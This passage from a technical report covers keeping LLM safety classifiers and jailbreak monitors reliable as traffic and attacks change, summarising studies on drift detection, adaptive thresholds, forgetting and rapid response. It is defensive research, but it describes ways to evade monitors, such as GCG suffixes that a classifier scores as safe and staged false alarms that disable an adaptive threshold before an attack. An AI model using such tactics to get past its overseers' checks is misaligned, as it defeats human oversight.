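By that standard the detector succeeded in 694 cells, or 86.8%. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. The detector eventually raised an alarm in every cell, so the 106 failures were all false alarms, either before the change or on the benign stream. Delays depended on the combination of classifier and shift. Paraphrases took about 28 prompts to detect with DeBERTa but 86 with ShieldGemma, while GCG suffixes took longer with DeBERTa than with any other classifier. An operator who switches classifiers would have to measure the delay again.

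As Leong states, these numbers measure a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The stored reference was benign and the shifted prompts were mostly harmful. A classifier that correctly gives harmful prompts high scores would set off the detector, so an alarm in this test can mean that the classifier is working well. The long-context results have another problem because the software cut each text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless surrounding text in 200 of the 300 examples.

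Leong also ran a smaller experiment, closer to what operators fear, by streaming 22 GCG prompts through all four classifiers after DeBERTa had scored them as safe. With DeBERTa's scores, the detector missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because the attacks' scores looked like those of normal traffic. With Llama Guard's scores, it raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs, because the same suffixes hadn't worked on Llama Guard. Comparing the two classifiers' scores prompt by prompt worked better. Flagging large disagreements caught 37 of 49 GCG prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe after the attack, compared with 6 when the suffix was random text of equal length.

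The main test also replaced all traffic with shifted prompts at once. In a simulation where only a constant share of the traffic was shifted, the KS detector needed a share of 20% to succeed in at least 80% of streams. Two detectors that add up small deviations over time, CUSUM and an exponentially weighted average, needed a share of 4% and took more than 900 prompts. In the running example, attacks make up 0.01% of traffic, so even a tenfold increase would bring them only to 0.1%, well below either share. These score-based detectors are therefore better suited to a single account's traffic, or to very large campaigns, than to a service's whole traffic.

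When Leong made benign traffic more varied by mixing ordinary requests, code, creative writing and long conversations, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm threshold on a representative sample lowered it to 2.6%. He ran this experiment only on DeBERTa. CUSUM's false alarm rate rose to about 100% in one run on mixed traffic but hardly changed in another, and he could not reconcile the two results.

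The size of the reference also mattered. In one comparison, where shifted prompts gradually rose to 30% of traffic, the KS detector found the change in 4 of 10 streams with a reference of 100 scores and in all 10 with a reference of 500. For long deployments, Leong recommends a reference that moves with the traffic. This would prevent alarms from benign drift, but an attacker could move the reference, which isn't possible with a fixed one.

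### Why conformal reweighting collapsed

After an alarm, an operator may want to repair the monitor's decisions without waiting for new labels. Leong tried this with conformal prediction, a method that turns a classifier's output into a set of plausible labels. The method gives each example in a labelled calibration set a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the classifier's probability for the correct label, and finds the 90th percentile of these scores. For a new prompt, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than that percentile. The monitor uses the label if the set contains exactly one, and abstains otherwise.

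Coverage is the share of prompts whose prediction set contains the right label. It is at least 90% on average if new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration set, but it can fall far after a shift. For Llama Guard, it fell from 89% to 17.5% on paraphrased prompts.

The standard fix is to give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. The right weight is a density ratio, the probability of a prompt in new traffic divided by its probability in old traffic. Leong estimated this ratio by training a logistic regression on prompt embeddings to tell old prompts from new ones. Old prompts that the regression scored as more likely to be new got higher weights. He limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

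For three of the four classifiers, every calibration prompt ended up with the minimum weight, 0.1. Each embedding had between 768 and 4,096 numbers, but there were only a few hundred prompts, and with that ratio a linear classifier can nearly always separate any two groups perfectly. The regression therefore gave each calibration prompt a probability of essentially 1 of being old, which produced the minimum weight. Since only relative weights matter, equal weights leave the calibration set as it was before the repair. Coverage for Llama Guard on paraphrases rose only from 17.5% to 19%.

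The software reported no error, and the usual diagnostic, the effective sample size, was misleading. It was 300 out of 300, which is normally a sign that nothing is wrong with the weights.

A control experiment supports this explanation. Leong split ordinary embeddings from Text-Moderation into two random groups with no shift between them. The regression separated the groups with 94% accuracy on its training data but did no better than chance on held-out data, and 30% of the weights fell to the minimum. Compressing the embeddings with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, removed the problem. On public jailbreaks, compression to 32 numbers raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, coverage collapsed again for both models.

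The recovered coverage is weaker evidence than it appears. Reweighting by density ratios assumes that only the inputs change, but all calibration prompts were benign and all evaluated prompts were harmful, so the test changed the share of attacks as well as the wording. A prediction set containing both labels also counts as covered, so a monitor could reach 100% coverage by abstaining on every prompt. Leong did not measure how often the monitor abstained.

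### Moving the threshold after every benign prompt

Reweighting requires an estimate of how the traffic has changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid that estimate by adjusting a single number after each observed error. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, showed that this is a special case of a rule that moves a threshold directly. Neither paper is about safety monitors, but the rule carries over to one whose benign prompts the operator can identify. Write q for the threshold, γ for the step size and r for the target false positive rate. After each benign prompt,

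new q = q + γ·(e − r)

where e is 1 if the monitor flagged the prompt and 0 if it let the prompt pass. A false alarm raises the threshold by γ(1 − r), and a correct pass lowers it by γr. With a target of 1%, one false alarm raises the threshold by 0.99γ and 99 correct passes lower it by the same amount, so the threshold stays level on average only when 1% of benign prompts cause an alarm.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After T benign prompts, the total movement of the threshold is γ times the sum of all the terms e − r. Dividing by γT gives

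actual false positive rate − r = (final q − initial q) / (γT)

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move far outside that range. When it is above 1, nothing is flagged, so it falls, and when it is below 0, everything is flagged, so it rises. The numerator is therefore at most 1 + γ in absolute value, and the false positive rate differs from its target by at most (1 + γ)/(γT).

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments. With that value the bound is 201/T. For a 1% target:

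| Benign prompts so far | Guaranteed range of the average false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% to 3.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.98% to 1.02% |

The bound holds however the traffic changes, even if an adversary chooses the prompts. But it limits only the average since the start, so a monitor could flag far too many prompts in the morning and almost none in the afternoon and still satisfy it.

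Gibbs and Candès tested their method on daily stock-market volatility, with prediction intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over rolling two-year periods, their method's coverage differed from 90% by no more than chance would explain, while a fixed level failed badly for some stocks, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. Their method did well on all twelve stocks they examined, though the four they plot in the main text are ones where the fixed level clearly failed. Leong lists this family of methods as future work for safety classifiers.

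The original form of the rule can be dangerous at a 1% target. It adjusts the nominal error level, which starts at 0.01, instead of the threshold. With a step size of 0.005, three false alarms in a row push that level below zero, and the rule then sets the threshold to infinity. The monitor flags nothing until about 97 benign prompts have passed. An attacker could cause those false alarms with harmless prompts that look suspicious and then send the real attack. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that adjusting the threshold directly, on the scale of the scores, avoids these infinite values. In that version, the same three false alarms raise the threshold by only about 0.015.

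A smaller step size γ makes the threshold steadier but slower to follow a change, as a smaller update fraction does for a decaying average. Gibbs and Candès derive an error bound that is lowest when γ is proportional to the square root of the drift per step, but operators don't know that drift. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), addresses the choice of step size. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) lets the steps shrink over time. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), shrinking steps give a more stable threshold, whereas with a fixed step the threshold keeps fluctuating. Shrinking steps also make the threshold slow to respond to late changes, as cumulative weighting does.

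Other successors are designed to react sooner. Angelopoulos and colleagues add a second model that predicts the next scores, so the threshold can move before a daily or seasonal pattern causes errors. In a test on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, the official ensemble's 80% intervals missed the true number in 8 of 10 weeks during the winter wave of 2020–21, and the corrected intervals missed it in 3.

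*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the prediction sets are built but keeps the same rule for the error level. The long-run guarantee still holds because it depends only on the sequence of errors. For the same reason, an operator can retrain a monitor's classifier without losing the guarantee on its false positive rate, as long as the new scores stay in the same range.

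### Why missed attacks can rise

The guarantee covers only benign prompts. A classifier that gave every prompt a random score would satisfy it while catching about 1% of attacks.

A simple model shows how false alarms and missed attacks trade off. Suppose the scores of benign prompts and of attacks both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale without upper or lower limits. The threshold is set for a 1% false positive rate, and 20% of attacks score below it. Then users start asking harder chemistry questions, and benign scores rise while attack scores stay the same:

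| Rise in benign scores | Fixed threshold: false positives | Fixed threshold: missed attacks | Moving threshold: false positives | Moving threshold: missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 20% | 1% | 37% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 20% | 1% | 56% |

The drift has made attacks harder to separate from benign prompts, and no threshold can undo that. A fixed threshold produces extra alarms, which the operator notices, while a moving one keeps the alarm rate normal but misses more attacks, which few operators can count. If attackers instead learn to write prompts that score lower, benign scores don't change, so the threshold doesn't move.

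The rule also depends on knowing which flagged prompts were benign. An operator without reviewers might treat every alarm as false, but the rule would then hold the total alarm rate at 1%. If attacks grew to 2% of traffic, the rule would raise the threshold until at least half of them went undetected.

### Thresholds on real traffic

Many developers set a threshold once, on a curated set of benign prompts, and expect the false positive rate to stay the same in deployment. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this with four jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal states and one that reads only text. They ran each detector on four chat models and twelve attack families. They set each threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to benign prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real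 user prompts.

The false positive rate usually rose well above the 5% target. For MTK, which compares a prompt's path through the model's layers with stored benign and malicious examples, the rate was 11.6% to 27.2% on ToxicChat. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the target. The small calibration samples explain only part of the increase. With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could produce a rate of up to about 9%, and MTK thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave fewer false positives. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, which both contain real prompts, than from Dolly to either.

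Setting the threshold on real prompts brought false positives back near 5%, but it reduced the share of attacks caught. The results for a linear probe were:

| Chat model | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
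| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The probe was the same in both cases. The Dolly threshold gave high detection rates but two to four times as many false alarms as intended. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, which Tehabsim and colleagues consider closer to what is practical for a deployed service, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the families.

These averages include attack families that a detector misses almost entirely. On Llama-3, MTK had a ROC-AUC of 0.918 for an attack called SAA, which appends a suffix to the request, but at the 5% threshold it caught only 0.2% of SAA prompts. Nearly all of them scored above most benign prompts but just below the threshold. On Llama-2, the share of SAA prompts caught rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. If the threshold keeps moving in small steps, the detector could repeatedly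 switch between missing and catching such a family while the false positive rate hardly changes. An operator can check for this by testing every new threshold on stored examples of each attack family.

The attackers in this study did not adapt to the detectors, so the detection rates are probably higher than they would be against attackers who did. The study also used ToxicChat and WildChat in place of deployment traffic, and another service's users may differ from the users in both datasets.

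A single threshold can do as well as more complicated methods if a suitable calibration set is available. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues applied a calibrated threshold to a separate verifier model's output. This was competitive with monitors that use sequential hypothesis tests in experiments on mathematical reasoning and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output).

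### Recognising a new attack method

A general change detector raises an alarm when attackers switch from one known jailbreak to another, even though the monitor may already handle both. An operator deciding whether to retrain wants to know if the attacks are new. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, check whether any known attack method explains the latest attack prompts.

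The detector Persist-3 stores the target chatbot's activations on examples of each known attack method. For a new prompt, it computes a p-value for each method, roughly the share of that method's stored examples that are at least as unusual as the prompt. A small p-value counts as evidence against the method. Persist-3 averages this evidence for each method over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if even the lowest average exceeds a limit three times in a row. Each decision depends only on the latest 12 prompts, so an earlier attack method soon stops affecting the decisions.

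Qian and colleagues compared Persist-3, a detector with this kind of short memory, with SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream. They held out one of eleven attack methods at a time and set both detectors' limits using only known methods. Persist-3 detected the unseen method in 45.8% of streams and SR-DKW in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method, and when attackers switched between two known methods, each did so in fewer than 1% of streams. Restricting SR-DKW to the last ten prompts cut its detection rate to 37.7%, which suggests that its advantage came from the long history, because weak evidence that persists for hundreds of prompts doesn't add up to an alarm within ten.

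Across the eleven methods, the detection rate for a new method rose with its distance from the nearest known method (correlation 0.98). A new jailbreak that closely resembles an old one is therefore unlikely to be flagged as new.

In a replay of recorded attacks on Llama-2, Qian and colleagues also used the alarm to send all later prompts in a stream to stricter review. MTK alone intercepted 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Adding Persist-3 raised this to 47.1%, and adding SR-DKW raised it to 49.7%. The extra reviews covered 8% and 10.9% of the prompts in those streams, respectively. These figures assume that every reviewed attack is stopped, so the real gain could be smaller.

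The method also assumes that the stream contains only attack prompts. Benign prompts would fit no known attack method, so they could look like a new one. An operator therefore has to filter them out first, using a monitor that may miss the new attacks. Attackers can also change methods before 12 prompts have arrived. Qian and colleagues found that this weakens detection, most of all when prompts from the new method alternate with prompts from known ones.

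## Keeping rare and returning attacks while learning new ones

Each update has to teach the classifier new attacks without losing older ones, including rare ones that nobody has tried for months.

### Two opposite failures

Suppose reviewers find 40 examples of an attack in one week and none afterwards. If each example's weight halves every week, then after eight weeks the 40 examples together have 40 × 2^(−8) ≈ 0.16 times the weight of one new example. A classifier that minimises weighted errors would then miss all 40 if that avoided a single error on a recent benign prompt.

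Cumulative retraining keeps the classifier able to detect the old attack, but the classifier may learn little about a new one. If 200 of 1,000,000 stored examples show the new attack, they carry 0.02% of the weight. A flexible classifier may still learn them if they look unlike everything else. But if catching them means flagging more than 200 benign prompts, the classifier makes fewer total errors by missing them all.

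The operator can give each new example a weight w, so that the new examples make up 200w / (200w + 999,800) of the total training weight. This share reaches 1% when w is about 50. Training can then produce a classifier that catches the new attack even if doing so causes about 10,000 false alarms in the training data.

The extra weight also multiplies labelling errors. If 10 of the 200 examples are actually harmless, a weight of 50 makes them count as much as 500 ordinary ones. Weighting also adds no new wordings, so the classifier may learn the 200 it has and miss an attack worded differently.

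### Lost weight and overwritten parameters

If a classifier misses an old attack because the attack has too little weight in the training data, an operator who still has the examples can easily fix this by giving them more weight and training a new classifier from scratch. A neural network can also stop detecting old attacks because of fine-tuning. To save time, operators often fine-tune the current network on the latest data instead of training a new one on everything. Fine-tuning changes the parameters to reduce errors on the latest data without measuring errors on older attacks, so the network can get worse at detecting them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

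A logistic regression shows how this happens. Write x_new for the features of a new prompt, y for its label (1 for an attack, 0 for benign), p for the predicted probability of an attack and η for the size of the training step. One step on the new prompt changes the score of an old prompt by

η · (y − p) · (x_new · x_old)

If the new prompt is benign, y − p is negative, so the update lowers the score of an old attack with similar features and doesn't change the score of one whose features don't overlap. A month of benign chemistry questions could therefore make the classifier stop detecting an old chemistry jailbreak but not one about hacking. Exponential decay reduces the influence of both attacks at the same rate.

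To find out which problem they have, operators can train a second classifier from scratch on all stored examples. If it catches the old attack and the fine-tuned classifier doesn't, fine-tuning probably overwrote what the network had learned.

### Separate decay and an attack archive

Benign prompts and attacks can have different half-lives. Benign traffic is plentiful and changes with the users, so an operator can let old examples lose their weight within weeks. Attacks are rare and can return, so their half-life should be longer. With a half-life of 52 weeks, the burst of 40 attack examples still counts as much as 36 new ones after eight weeks and 20 after a year.

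Giving attacks a longer half-life than benign prompts inflates their apparent share of the data. At 1,000 prompts an hour, with one attack per 10,000 prompts, about 17 attacks arrive each week. Their total weight levels off at about 24 examples with a one-week half-life and about 1,260 with a 52-week one. If benign prompts keep the one-week half-life, the 52-week half-life makes attacks look 52 times as common as they are. In a logistic regression, this adds roughly ln 52 ≈ 4 to the log-odds of every prompt. The ranking of prompts may be no worse, but the operator has to reset the threshold using recent benign prompts, or the monitor will flag far too many prompts.

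Separate decay can also teach the classifier to flag prompts for being old rather than harmful. If nearly all the old examples in the training set are attacks, an outdated product name or prompt format becomes a sign of an attack. Keeping some benign prompts from the same weeks as the old attacks, at a similar weight, removes this shortcut.

An attack archive treats old and new examples the same. The operator groups known attacks into families and gives each family a fixed share of the training weight, so an attacker who floods the service with one kind of attack doesn't reduce the weight of the others. For example, suppose there are 1,000,000 benign prompts with a weight of 1 each, and attacks get 1% of the total weight. If 50 families share that equally, each has a weight of about 200, which is about 5 per example in a family of 40 and 0.1 per example in a family of 2,000. To protect the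 archive, the operator can let routine updates add examples but allow only a person to delete them.

An archive also has drawbacks. Each new attack family either reduces the share of the others or raises the total weight of attacks, and with it the risk of false alarms. Stored attacks may contain dangerous or private material. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), on the safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4, mentions that retention and privacy constraints apply to its monitoring of harmful interactions. An archive for a probe should store each attack's text as well as its activations, so that the operator can recompute the activations after a model update.

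### Replay and penalties on changed predictions

An archive helps only if the model trains on its examples. Replay mixes stored examples into each fine-tuning round. A training batch of 32 prompts might contain 24 new ones and 8 from storage, so every step also measures errors on older data. Attacks must be added to the stored sample deliberately, because if one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none.

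An operator can also penalise the new classifier for departing from the old one's outputs. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, tested both remedies on classifiers that detect malicious phone apps. They were mainly interested in regressions, items that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong. Average accuracy can hide these, because

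loss of accuracy = share of new errors − share of corrected errors

Suppose a classifier is tested on the same 1,000 attacks before and after an update. If it now catches 80 old attacks that it used to miss, but misses 50 that it used to catch, its detection rate rises by 3 percentage points, yet 50 attacks that had stopped working now work again.

The penalty that Ghiani and colleagues add to the training loss is, for each training example,

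(α + β·c) · ½ · (new output − old output)²

where c is 1 if the old classifier was right about the example and 0 if it was wrong. They set α to 1 and β to 0.5, so a change costs 1.5 units on an app that the old version classified correctly and 1 unit on an app that it got wrong. The penalty therefore also resists corrections, including on new malware that the old classifier missed. Raising α reduced regressions but also lowered the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with the share of malware caught.

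Their main classifier was a small neural network, which they updated with three months of apps at a time. The results below are averages over all updates on TESSERACT, a collection of apps from 2014 to 2018. Regressions are given as a share of all malware in the test data.

| Training data and method | Past and current apps: malware caught | Past and current apps: regressions | Current and future apps: malware caught | Current and future apps: regressions |
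|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest apps only | 84.9% | 2.92% | 70.8% | 2.09% |
| Newest apps and replay | 85.7% | 2.28% | 69.6% | 1.82% |
| Newest apps and penalty | 81.3% | 1.75% | 61.9% | 0.76% |
| Newest apps, replay and penalty | 81.4% | 1.33% | 64.0% | 0.65% |
| All apps so far | 92.3% | 0.54% | 71.1% | 1.04% |

The penalty cut regressions on current and future apps by almost two-thirds, but the classifier's detection rate fell by 9 percentage points. A classifier that detects less malware has fewer correct detections to lose, but that explains only a small part of the fall in regressions. The drop in detection depended on the data and the network. On ELSA, a collection from 2017 to 2019, the penalty cut regressions on past and current apps from 3.17% to 1.05%, while detection fell only from 84.0% to 83.7%. With a deeper network on the same collection, regressions fell from 7.08% to 3.35%,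 but detection fell from 76.3% to 63.9%.

Replay had a modest effect when it stored only 200 apps. In a separate test, larger stores of up to 1,000 apps cut regressions by nearly half with little effect on detection. Two older methods, EWC and SI, estimate which parameters matter for earlier data and penalise changes to them. Neither reduced regressions on ELSA compared with plain fine-tuning.

Training on all the data worked best overall. It caught the most past malware and did about as well on future apps as training on the newest apps alone. Antivirus companies look for alternatives because they receive hundreds of thousands of new malware samples a day. If only 100 in a million prompts to a safety monitor are attacks, its operator can keep every known attack and discard only benign prompts. But malware made up about a tenth of the apps in these collections, so the experiments don't test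 whether a classifier learns from 200 new attack examples among a million.

Forgetting was much worse when Ghiani and colleagues trained a classifier to name each app's malware family, adding new families ten at a time, up to 100. With replay from a store of 1,000 apps (about ten per family by the end), accuracy on earlier families fell by an average of 23 points, compared with 3 points when training used all the data. Adding the penalty to replay barely helped. Naming families is harder than flagging malware, and the dataset had no time order, so these numbers don't apply directly to a monitor.

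The whole study also assumed correct labels and access to the old classifier's outputs. For ELSA, it left out apps that one to nine antivirus scanners had flagged, which are probably the hardest to label.

### Choosing which new examples to learn from

A higher weight treats all new examples alike, though the classifier can learn more from some than from others. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) updates a classifier of toxic comments on 800 recent examples that are difficult for it. The system compares new comments with a reference on five signals: overall wording, attacks on identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty, the toxicity it predicts and the toxic comments it misses. It starts an update when any signal exceeds its limit.

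On later comments from Civil Comments, a collection of online discussion, the change in overall wording was 0.08, far below the 0.30 limit that would trigger an update. But the share of comments attacking identity groups had risen by 3.3 percentage points, which was enough to trigger one. Xin and colleagues chose the limits, so a lower limit for wording might also have triggered the update.

The 800 examples consist of

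- 280 toxic comments to which the classifier gives low scores
- 200 comments attacking identity groups that it is likely to miss
- 200 harmless comments to which it gives high scores
- 120 comments on which it is most uncertain

The harmless comments keep the classifier from simply flagging more comments of every kind. Training then changes only the final layer and a small set of added parameters.

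On Civil Comments, the share of toxic comments caught rose from 84.5% to 87.8% with the difficult examples and to 85.0% with 800 randomly chosen comments, half of them toxic. Xin and colleagues also trained a classifier on one collection of comments and moved it to DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The detection rate there rose from 71.1% to 85.2% with the difficult examples and to 81.7% with random ones.

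The DynaHate result is weaker than it looks, because the threshold changed along with the classifier. Xin and colleagues set the original threshold on old data, but they set the new one on DynaHate comments, aiming to catch at least 85% of the toxic ones. The new threshold alone might have produced much of the gain, and they didn't test the original classifier with a new threshold. Their accuracy figures imply that the share of harmless comments flagged rose from about 63% to 71%. On Civil Comments, that share stayed near 21% while detection improved, so the classifier itself probably got better there.

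Xin and colleagues updated the classifiers without replaying any old comments and didn't test them on the original data afterward, so nobody knows what the classifiers forgot. Selecting difficult examples also requires labels for the whole pool of recent comments. In the running example, where a monitor misses 20 attacks per million prompts, collecting 280 missed attacks would take 14 million prompts.

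### Generating variants of a few examples

In the first days of a new jailbreak, an operator may have only one example. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, used a language model to turn one example into many. Their best method had four steps:

1. Collect a successful jailbreak of each new kind.
2. Ask a language model to summarise how it works and write 1,000 similar prompts with other harmful goals.
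3. Fine-tune the classifier on the observed jailbreaks, the generated variants and ordinary benign prompts.
4. Reset the threshold so that the system refuses as many prompts as before.

They tested this by using the classifier Llama Guard 2 to screen for six kinds of jailbreak on three chatbots. With one observed example of each kind, the success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for modified versions of those attacks.

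One of their comparisons shows why a higher weight alone isn't enough. When they repeated the observed example instead of generating variants, 12% of attacks across both test sets still succeeded. With 1,000 variants of each kind, about 1.3% succeeded. Both cases used the same amount of training data, so the improvement came from the variety of wordings and goals.

Generating variants also multiplies labeling mistakes. If a harmless prompt is mistaken for an attack, the operator may generate 1,000 harmless prompts and label them all as attacks. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know the method could design jailbreaks to exploit it. Their experiment gave the classifier examples of all six kinds of attack in the same update, so it measured how fast a classifier learns but not whether it still detects those attacks after later updates.

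### What developers have published since

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of the same approach on about 16,000 prompts from people hired or invited to break its classifiers. Anthropic split the prompts by date and trained on variants of the earlier half. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. A split by date is more realistic than a random one because the classifier can't learn from later attacks. But both halves came from the same body of red-teaming data, so the test doesn't cover an attack that returns after a long absence.

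Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deployment could add days. The false positive rate on difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected that generating more harmless questions on advanced biology would reduce these false positives.

Anthropic estimated that, for real incidents, adjusting a classifier often takes 1 to 10 days and developing a new kind of defence takes weeks to months. For example, attacks led Cunningham and colleagues to develop a new kind of defence, a classifier redesigned to read questions and answers together.

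Some of Anthropic's published tests reuse old attacks. In 2025, it tested a new classifier system on attacks that outside testers had found against an early version. The new system blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the previous one, so at most 1.7% of the attacks could have been blocked by the previous system but missed by the new one. In their later system, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of one first-stage classifier so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal red-teaming collections.

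OpenAI describes a similar cycle for its ChatGPT Atlas browser agent, which can read web pages and act on a user's behalf. According to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), an automated attacker searches for malicious instructions that the agent would follow if it found them on a web page or in an email. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore them, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. This training changes the agent rather than a monitor, but OpenAI also uses the attacks to improve monitoring.

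Prioritizing successful attacks focuses training on where the agent is weakest. But an attack the agent has learned to resist could drop out of training, and a later update could then overwrite that resistance. OpenAI gives no figures on how well updated agents resist older attacks or how many older attacks it replays.

None of these Anthropic and OpenAI publications gives a rule for weighting old examples against new ones. The companies may have unpublished rules, and Anthropic's safeguards report is a redacted version of an internal document.

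### An attack that returns after a year

If the attack with 40 examples disappears for 52 weeks and then returns, its examples will have almost no weight left with a one-week half-life for all data. Their total weight will be 20 with a 52-week half-life for attacks, and still 40 in an archive without decay.

Operators who fine-tune every week also need replay, because stored examples don't affect the parameters unless the classifier trains on them. Small losses add up. If each update made the classifier miss 3% of the attacks it still caught in a family, and no later update recovered them, then after 52 updates it would catch only 21% of the attacks it caught at the start. At 1% per update, it would catch 59%. Real classifiers recover some attacks by chance, so these figures are pessimistic.

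A penalty on changed predictions gives weaker protection than replay, because it applies only to prompts in the current training round. If none of those prompts resembles an old attack, the classifier can stop detecting that attack without incurring any penalty. Applying the penalty to replayed attacks as well fixes this.

The attack may also return in a different form. Storing variants alongside the 40 originals should help if attackers change only the wording or the goal. Peng and colleagues' results on modified attacks support this, though they tested the classifier right after the update rather than a year later.

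Some old attacks aren't worth keeping in the training archive. Ghiani and colleagues point out that a few malware families can stay active for years, but performance on new data may matter more where threats quickly become obsolete. A chatbot operator can check whether an archived jailbreak still works by running it against the current model with the monitor switched off. If it no longer works, training on it may cause false alarms without preventing any harm. But it could start working again after the next model update, so moving it to cold storage is safer than deleting it.

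### A policy change that makes old labels wrong

The same remedies do damage when an operator changes its policy. Suppose users have asked 100 questions a week about a certain software flaw for three years, and the operator now reverses its rule on them. If nobody corrects the old labels, the new ones must outweigh them before a classifier trained on the weighted data is likely to follow the new rule. With the same volume of questions, this takes:

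| Weighting | Operator prohibits what it used to allow | Operator allows what it used to prohibit |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life of one week for all data | 1 week | 1 week |
| One week for benign prompts, 52 weeks for attacks | about 6 days | about 286 weeks |
| One week for benign prompts, no decay for attacks | about 6 days | never |
| Cumulative retraining | 156 weeks | 156 weeks |

Separate decay works well when the policy becomes stricter, because the outdated labels are benign and fade quickly. When the policy becomes more permissive, the outdated labels are the attack labels that the operator chose to protect, so the monitor would keep flagging permitted questions for more than five years, or indefinitely with a permanent archive.

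Storing each example with the rule that made it harmful or benign lets the operator find the affected examples when a rule changes, relabel or remove them, and leave the rest of the archive alone. Generated variants need the same treatment as the prompts they came from. This is better than shortening the half-life for all attacks, which would also deal with outdated labels but would discard correct labels for every other kind of attack.

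If training also penalises changes from the old classifier's outputs, the operator has to switch off that penalty for the relabelled questions. With the settings that Ghiani and colleagues used, the penalty on a relabelled question only falls from 1.5 to 1.

Anthropic's classifiers learn mostly from generated examples. A written constitution lists what is prohibited, what is permitted, and what is permitted but close to the prohibited topics, and a language model writes training examples for each category. After a policy change, developers can edit the constitution and generate new examples. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the earlier Anthropic paper, presents such edits as a quick way to adapt to new threats. Developers still have to relabel archived real attacks, because editing the constitution doesn't change their labels.

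Neither update experiment covers policy changes that alter the correct labels. Ghiani and colleagues assume that labels are correct, and Xin and colleagues leave policy changes to future work. After a policy change, an operator needs to count regressions against the new labels. Otherwise, every output that correctly changed will look like an error.

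## Labels for updates: human review, self-labelling and their blind spots

An operator knows which labels a policy change has made out of date, but labels on new traffic can be wrong without anyone noticing. Giving recent data extra weight then reinforces the errors. Suppose 100 prompts in one week use a new jailbreak, and the current classifier labels them for the next training round. If it recognises only 30, the other 70 enter the training data as benign. At 50 times the normal weight, the 100 prompts count as 3,500 benign examples and 1,500 attacks, so retraining pushes the classifier further towards letting the jailbreak through.

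Labels for recent prompts can come from four sources:

| Source | Cost per label | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | High | Hours to days | Reviewers see only a small part of the traffic |
| Later evidence, such as an abuse investigation | Low once the evidence exists | Weeks to months | The monitor has to work without the label until then |
| The classifier itself (self-labelling) | Almost nothing | None | Its own mistakes become training data |
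| An independent test of what a prompt does | Several model runs | Minutes | Attacks that fail in the test go unnoticed |

Human labels are usually the most reliable, but there are never enough of them. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026), a study of malware detection, puts a typical analyst's capacity at about 80 samples a day. Reviewing prompts is probably faster than examining apps, but even at 1,000 prompts a day, one reviewer would need 1,000 working days to label a million.

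### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow et al., 2025) tests whether a jailbreak classifier can keep up with new attacks without new human labels. The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The benign prompts come from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked these by hand.

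The other 3,000 jailbreaks are simulated. Piet and colleagues took 76 templates from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and drew ten for each day. About half the draws favoured the templates with the most votes, which novices would find first. The rest favoured templates that were gaining votes fastest, as experienced users might. The researchers gave nearly every jailbreak its own harmful question so that the classifier couldn't memorise the questions.

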